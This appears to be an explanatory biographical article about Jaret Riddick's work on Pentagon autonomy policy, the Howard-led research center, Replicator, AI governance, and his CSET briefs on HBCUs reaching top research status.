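According to the same biography, Riddick provided "strategic analysis" for the newest university-affiliated research center (UARC), a university organization with a long-term contract to do research for the DoD in a chosen field. The new center was the fifteenth UARC, the first sponsored by the Air Force and the first led by a historically Black college or university (HBCU).

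Castrejon (2023) wrote in *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center* that the Air Force and the DoD announced the plan in June 2022. The Air Force sought proposals in September, and the DoD announced on 23 January 2023 that it had selected Howard University, in Washington, DC. Howard leads a group that began with eight other HBCUs. The center was meant to do research and to help one of them reach R1, the top research tier, within five years.

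The center studies "tactical autonomy", and its three lines of research are "trust in mission autonomy", collaboration between machines, and teamwork between people and machines. The first is almost the full name of OPTIMA, which suggests that Riddick's ideas influenced the center's agenda, or that he and the Air Force's planners drew on the same ideas.

Riddick is a Howard graduate, but no available source shows that he helped choose the university. The Air Force Research Laboratory handled the call for proposals, and Riddick may have left the Pentagon before the DoD announced the winner. "Strategic analysis" could mean advising on whether the DoD needed such a center and what it should study, rather than judging the bids.

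Accounts of the center's budget also differ. The Air Force contract is worth $90 million and runs until 31 January 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon taps Howard University to lead HBCU ‘tactical autonomy’ research initiative*. That is $18 million a year for five years, which matches the annual figure in Howard University's *Building the UARC*. Other accounts give $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years. This may be what the Air Force planned to contribute before it signed the contract, and the $90 million may leave room for more work or money from other offices. The $90 million is the better figure for the contract, but the university may not have received all of it.

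### The post after Riddick

The DoD replaced Riddick's post with a broader one, Principal Director for Trusted AI and Autonomy. Sablon held it by June 2023 and still did in August 2024, according to OUSD(R&E)'s *The Importance of AI* (2024). She emphasized enemies who deceive or tamper with AI systems more than Riddick had in his public remarks. In 2025 she left to become chief technology officer of Riverside Research, a national security nonprofit, GovCon Wire reported.

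The Pentagon later dropped the post's field, Trusted AI and Autonomy, from its list of "critical technology areas". The list had 14 areas, each with its own principal director. Emil Michael, the under secretary, thought it had grown too long, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD R&E chief says Pentagon will trim ‘critical technology’ list*. On 17 November 2025 he cut it to six, the Department of War announced. The new list includes "Applied Artificial Intelligence" but has no separate entry for autonomy.

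Cameron Stanley took charge of Applied AI in January 2026 while also running the Pentagon's main AI office, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO picks six defense tech vets to lead Critical Technology Areas* (2026). That office is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website names only Stanley and his deputy. The Pentagon may still have a lower-ranking official for autonomy research, but it's unclear who.

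On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star officer. It would be much more powerful than Riddick's office, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", whereas Riddick could mostly only coordinate and advise. It isn't a direct successor to his post, since it is a military command rather than a research office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorize the command.

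## What did he argue at CSET, and what does he do now?

At CSET, Riddick wrote mainly about how the Pentagon could get autonomous machines to troops in large numbers and how it could make more use of historically Black universities for research. He also wrote shorter pieces on AI policy, the war in Ukraine and regional development. When he urged the government to act, he usually cited competition with China as the reason.

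### Delivering autonomy in large numbers

Riddick's first CSET article was a short response to Keonyeong Jeong, Yongseok Seo and Kyungmoo Heo, who had argued that South Korea's military research was too cut off from commercial technology. Riddick and Cole McFaul agreed in *Lessons From the Ukraine-Russia War*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that Ukraine had quickly put civilian technology to military use, while large companies accounted for almost 90 percent of South Korean defense firms' sales. They saw similar problems in the United States, where a few contractors dominate and inventing new technology has little connection to buying it.

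That last problem became more pressing on 28 August 2023, when Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator. The program would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The systems would be "attritable", or cheap enough to lose in combat.

Congress was already considering a related plan. In May, Representatives Rob Wittman and Dutch Ruppersberger had announced the Autonomous Systems Adoption & Policy Act, or ASAP Act, which would have created a Joint Autonomy Office inside the Pentagon's main AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). A Senate report on the 2024 defense budget recommended a smaller step, an extra $50 million for the CDAO to build an "autonomy enterprise platform".

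Riddick responded to both plans in *Delivering Battlefield Autonomy At-Scale for DOD*, which CSET published in September 2023. He asked whether the bill could guide the CDAO's work even without a new office, and how the network of laboratories, start-ups and innovation offices would have to change to deliver machines in large numbers. He also asked how a shared platform could best serve the armed services, industry and allies.

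Riddick thought the CDAO should supply tools and leave developing autonomy software to others. A team building a self-driving truck needs recordings from the truck's sensors, people to label what the recordings show, computers to store and process them, and ways to test each new version of the software. He considered these resources the most critical part of an autonomy program. If every program had to assemble its own, some would duplicate each other's work and others would go without. The CDAO could provide them once for everyone, including companies and allies.

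On the second question, Riddick thought the DoD was good at finding and testing new technology but poor at adopting it. The military commands that would use the machines had only occasional influence on their development. His answer to both this question and the third was for the CDAO to bring commanders, companies and the services' purchasing chiefs together once Replicator's two years were up. The CDAO would then coordinate the work for decades.

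Riddick was less consistent about how much power the CDAO should have. He advised against "another oversight office", since the services worried about rigid rules and waiting for decisions. But he also wrote that the department clearly needed an organization "empowered to oversee and drive" the delivery of autonomy, and he suggested the CDAO. These are different roles, because running a shared data library doesn't give an office authority over what the Navy buys.

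On 16 November 2023, Riddick joined a CSET panel on Replicator with colleagues Lauren Kahn, Michael O'Connor, Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco. They discussed which systems were available and what the DoD would have to do besides "buying more, faster". CSET published a recording of the discussion but no transcript.

By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands, according to press reports. This supports Riddick's view that delivering systems in large numbers would be the hard part. It doesn't show that his remedy would have worked, because shared software can't by itself speed up production or contracting. The Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon announced in 2026 is closer to his idea of an organization that drives delivery than to his idea of a shared platform.

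### AI policy

President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, covering safety standards, privacy, civil rights and competition. Riddick responded later that year in CSET's *Balancing AI Governance with Opportunity*. He objected mainly to the debate around the order, which he thought focused on AI's dangers and neglected its benefits.

Riddick discussed an article that divided the AI debate into three camps: progressives worried about social harms, "longtermists" worried about human extinction, and "AI hawks" worried about national security. He wrote that all three would lead to some kind of regulation, so each needed to consider what that regulation might prevent people from achieving. For example, rules meant to protect disadvantaged communities might also hold back technology that could help them.

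He was especially wary of the growing talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything. He argued that too much attention to what he called hypothetical concerns could distract from nearer problems and stifle innovation. Superintelligence has since become more central to policy, and the Pentagon has named its AI office after it.

Riddick had little evidence that the imbalance was doing harm. His main example was a social media post by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested that fear of contributing to human extinction was putting students off the field. Riddick didn't identify any provision of the order that would have blocked useful work, and he thought its approach to national security fitted well with existing DoD policy. He proposed judging every rule by a "yardstick on opportunity", but didn't explain how to weigh a lost opportunity against a prevented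 harm.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House later became more open to oversight and was considering a working group to study it, according to The Week's *AI*.

### The case for Black universities

Riddick's most detailed work at CSET was on historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) such as Howard. He made the basic case in an August 2023 Defense One article, *To compete with China in STEM, Pentagon should invest in HBCUs*. HBCUs are only 3 percent of American colleges, but they produce 25 percent of the country's Black graduates with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Yet in 2021 the DoD put only about $20 million into research capacity at HBCUs, less than a third of one percent of its $7.4 billion for science and engineering research at American universities.

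Riddick wanted the DoD to use Section 223 of the 2023 defense authorization act. The law authorizes a ten-year program to build up defense research at HBCUs and other minority-serving institutions and help some of them reach R1 status in the Carnegie Classification, which groups American universities by type and research activity. R1 universities tend to attract leading researchers, and that status can influence decisions about grants and partnerships.

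Section 223 also calls for "measurable milestones" on the way to R1. A 2022 National Academies study found that the DoD lacked the data to judge whether its earlier support for HBCU research had worked. Riddick suggested comparing the strongest HBCUs with similar universities that had recently reached R1, then using the differences to set targets.

In November 2023 the American Council on Education, which manages the classification, announced much simpler rules. The old method, which Section 223 still relied on, combined many measures into two scores, one for a university's total research and one for research per head. From 2025 a university could qualify for R1 by spending $50 million on research and development and awarding 70 research doctorates in a year. R2, the next tier, required $5 million and 20 doctorates.

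In *Top-Tier Research Status for HBCUs* (2025), Riddick and Brendan Oliss, a student research assistant at CSET, applied the new thresholds to the 11 HBCUs that had R2 status in 2021. The table shows the five most relevant cases, using 2021 figures. "Own funds" includes endowment income, gifts and general state funding.

| University | Research doctorates | Research spending | Share of doctorates in STEM | Share of spending from own funds |
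|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | 103 | $52.4 million | 24% | 23% |
| North Carolina A&T | 64 | $40.8 million | 54% | 34% |
| Morgan State | 71 | $20.6 million | 28% | 2% |
| Jackson State | 97 | $16.2 million | 4% | 9% |
| Florida A&M | 28 | $47.1 million | 18% | 8% |

Only Howard met both thresholds. In February 2025 it became the only HBCU among 187 R1 universities, regaining a status it had lost in 2005, according to The Hilltop's *Howard receives top research classification, marking milestone for HBCUs* (2025). North Carolina A&T came closest among the others. Riddick has degrees from both universities, but their top ranking is based on public data.

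Money was a bigger obstacle than doctorates for most of the 11. HBCUs made up 7.4 percent of the institutions that received federal research funding in 2021 but got 1.1 percent of the money. The widest gap was in what universities spent on research from their own funds. The average R2 HBCU spent $4.3 million, compared with $12.3 million at other R2 universities, largely because HBCUs have smaller endowments.

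R2 HBCUs also spent less on research for each doctorate they awarded, $462,000 compared with $639,000. Riddick and Oliss called this "overperformance", but they recognized that most of these universities awarded few STEM doctorates, and that a doctorate in history needs much less research money than one in engineering. They warned that the apparent efficiency might make R1 status harder to reach.

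The brief gives average research spending at R2 HBCUs as $21.1 million in one place and roughly $23 million in another. The second figure is more plausible, because the listed amounts from federal, state and local, and university sources already add up to about $22.5 million. Its endnotes also date Riddick's Defense One op-ed to 2022, a year too early.

### Would the recommendations work?

Riddick and Oliss wanted Congress, the DoD and HBCU leaders to update their plans under Section 223 to match the new rules. This is sensible, since milestones based on the old formula could steer a university toward the wrong goals. They also recommended more state and local money in the short term, citing North Dakota State University, which reached R1 with the help of heavy state investment.

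Their other two recommendations are harder to defend. They advised HBCUs seeking R1 status to raise the STEM share of their doctorates to at least 33 percent, and eventually 45 percent, and to fund at least 30 percent of their research themselves. They based these targets on what successful R1 universities had in common, but Howard reached R1 without meeting either. Stanford funded only 11 percent of its own research, and Tufts 7 percent. Florida A&M spent almost as much on research as Howard, although only 18 percent of its doctorates were in STEM.

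The brief reports that Kent State paid for 62 percent of its research spending from its own funds, the highest share among the newer R1 universities. This figure is unreliable because the brief gives the university's total research spending as $50.4 million, but the listed funding sources add up to about $73 million.

The targets may be more useful for keeping R1 status than for reaching it. Riddick and Oliss said they couldn't show that a high STEM share caused a university's success, but STEM research attracts larger federal grants. A university that barely passes $50 million could lose its place after a few bad years or another change in the rules, as Howard did in 2005.

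HBCUs may also have reason not to pursue R1 at all. The American Council on Education's *The Classification Paradox* (2024), based on interviews with HBCU leaders, describes a "striving culture" in which the pursuit of status conflicts with their universities' missions. The brief's STEM target shows how large that conflict could be. Jackson State awarded about four STEM doctorates in 2021 and would have to award about 42 more each year to reach 33 percent without cutting other programs. Riddick and Oliss did ask why a university that already produces many doctorates should nearly double its research spending just to reach R1.

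Many HBCU leaders still want R1 status. A group of them later formed the Association of HBCU Research Institutions, partly to help more universities move from R2 to R1, according to The EduLedger's *New HBCU Coalition Aims to Fast-Track Institutions to R1 Status*.

### Forecasts for the next R1 universities

Riddick twice pushed back his forecast for when North Carolina A&T could reach R1 status. In a 2024 CSET post, he thought it could do so in 2025–26 or soon after. The April 2025 brief moved this to 2026–27 or soon after. In *Top-Tier Research at HBCUs Beyond 2025* (July 2025), Riddick and Oliss expected it by the next Carnegie update in 2028.

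The university was still making progress. In 2023 it passed the spending threshold and narrowly missed the one for doctorates. The date is later partly because a university that meets both thresholds in 2026 still has to wait for Carnegie's next update.

Riddick and Oliss thought Morgan State could follow between 2028 and 2030, after its research spending rose to just below $50 million in 2023. That was more than double its eight-year average, so the forecast depends on the increase lasting. They also expected the number of R2 HBCUs to grow from 13 to about 20 by 2030. Federal research funding had become uncertain by mid-2025, and their main worry was that this could slow progress at all of these schools.

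The 2023 data also complicated their advice about universities' own funds. R1 universities that spent $50 million to $100 million on research paid almost twice as large a share of the cost from their own funds as those that spent over $1 billion. Using more of its own money may help a university reach R1, but the largest research universities rely more on federal grants.

### Diversity and regional policy

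In July 2024, Riddick applied the argument about unused talent to the whole country in *Different makes us stronger*, published in DefenseScoop. He wrote that women earned 60 percent of college degrees but only 40 percent of STEM degrees, and that other groups and rural areas showed similar gaps. Riddick, who had set up a diversity office at ARL, opposed the bans on diversity programs spreading across American campuses, although he accepted that some programs created after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 might need fixing.

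Riddick also argued, on security grounds, that policies that deepened racial divisions would make interference like Russia's in the 2016 election easier. A Senate committee had found that Russia targeted African Americans during that election to reduce turnout.

Riddick wrote that China produced 1.6 million STEM undergraduates in 2019 and the United States 412,000. China has about four times as many people, so the two countries were roughly level per person. Total numbers may still matter in a military competition, but the United States would have to almost quadruple its output to match China's, and better use of American talent could close only part of that gap. Riddick's figures for 2019 also vary, with just under 450,000 American graduates in the Defense One op-ed and 1.9 million Chinese graduates in the April 2025 brief.

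Riddick pointed to Lawrenceville, a neighborhood of Pittsburgh, as a model for developing poorer areas. Carnegie Mellon University opened a robotics center there around 1994, and the area now has a cluster of robotics companies known as "Robotics Row". But one success doesn't show that the approach would work in places without a leading robotics university, and Riddick didn't say how much the original residents had benefited.

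He returned to regional policy in a 2025 op-ed for the Council on Foreign Relations, written with Hayes Meredith. According to CSET, they argued that government support for industry in particular places was critical to the economy and national security.

### Leaving CSET

Riddick probably left CSET between April and July 2025. He appears as a senior fellow in the April brief but as a "former senior fellow" in the author note on the July article. Someone could have edited the note later, but it also lists Oliss as a recent graduate, which fits the summer of 2025. Riddick had probably been at CSET since January 2023, the date CSET gives for his staff page.

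By May 2026 Riddick was a senior advisor at a consulting firm. The firm's undated biography of him, *Jaret Riddick, Ph.D*, says he had "recently completed" his time at CSET. It doesn't name the firm or describe its business, but judging by the site's address, the firm is probably Strategic Marketing Innovations, a government-relations firm in Washington. It's unclear when he started, whether the job is full-time or which clients he advises.
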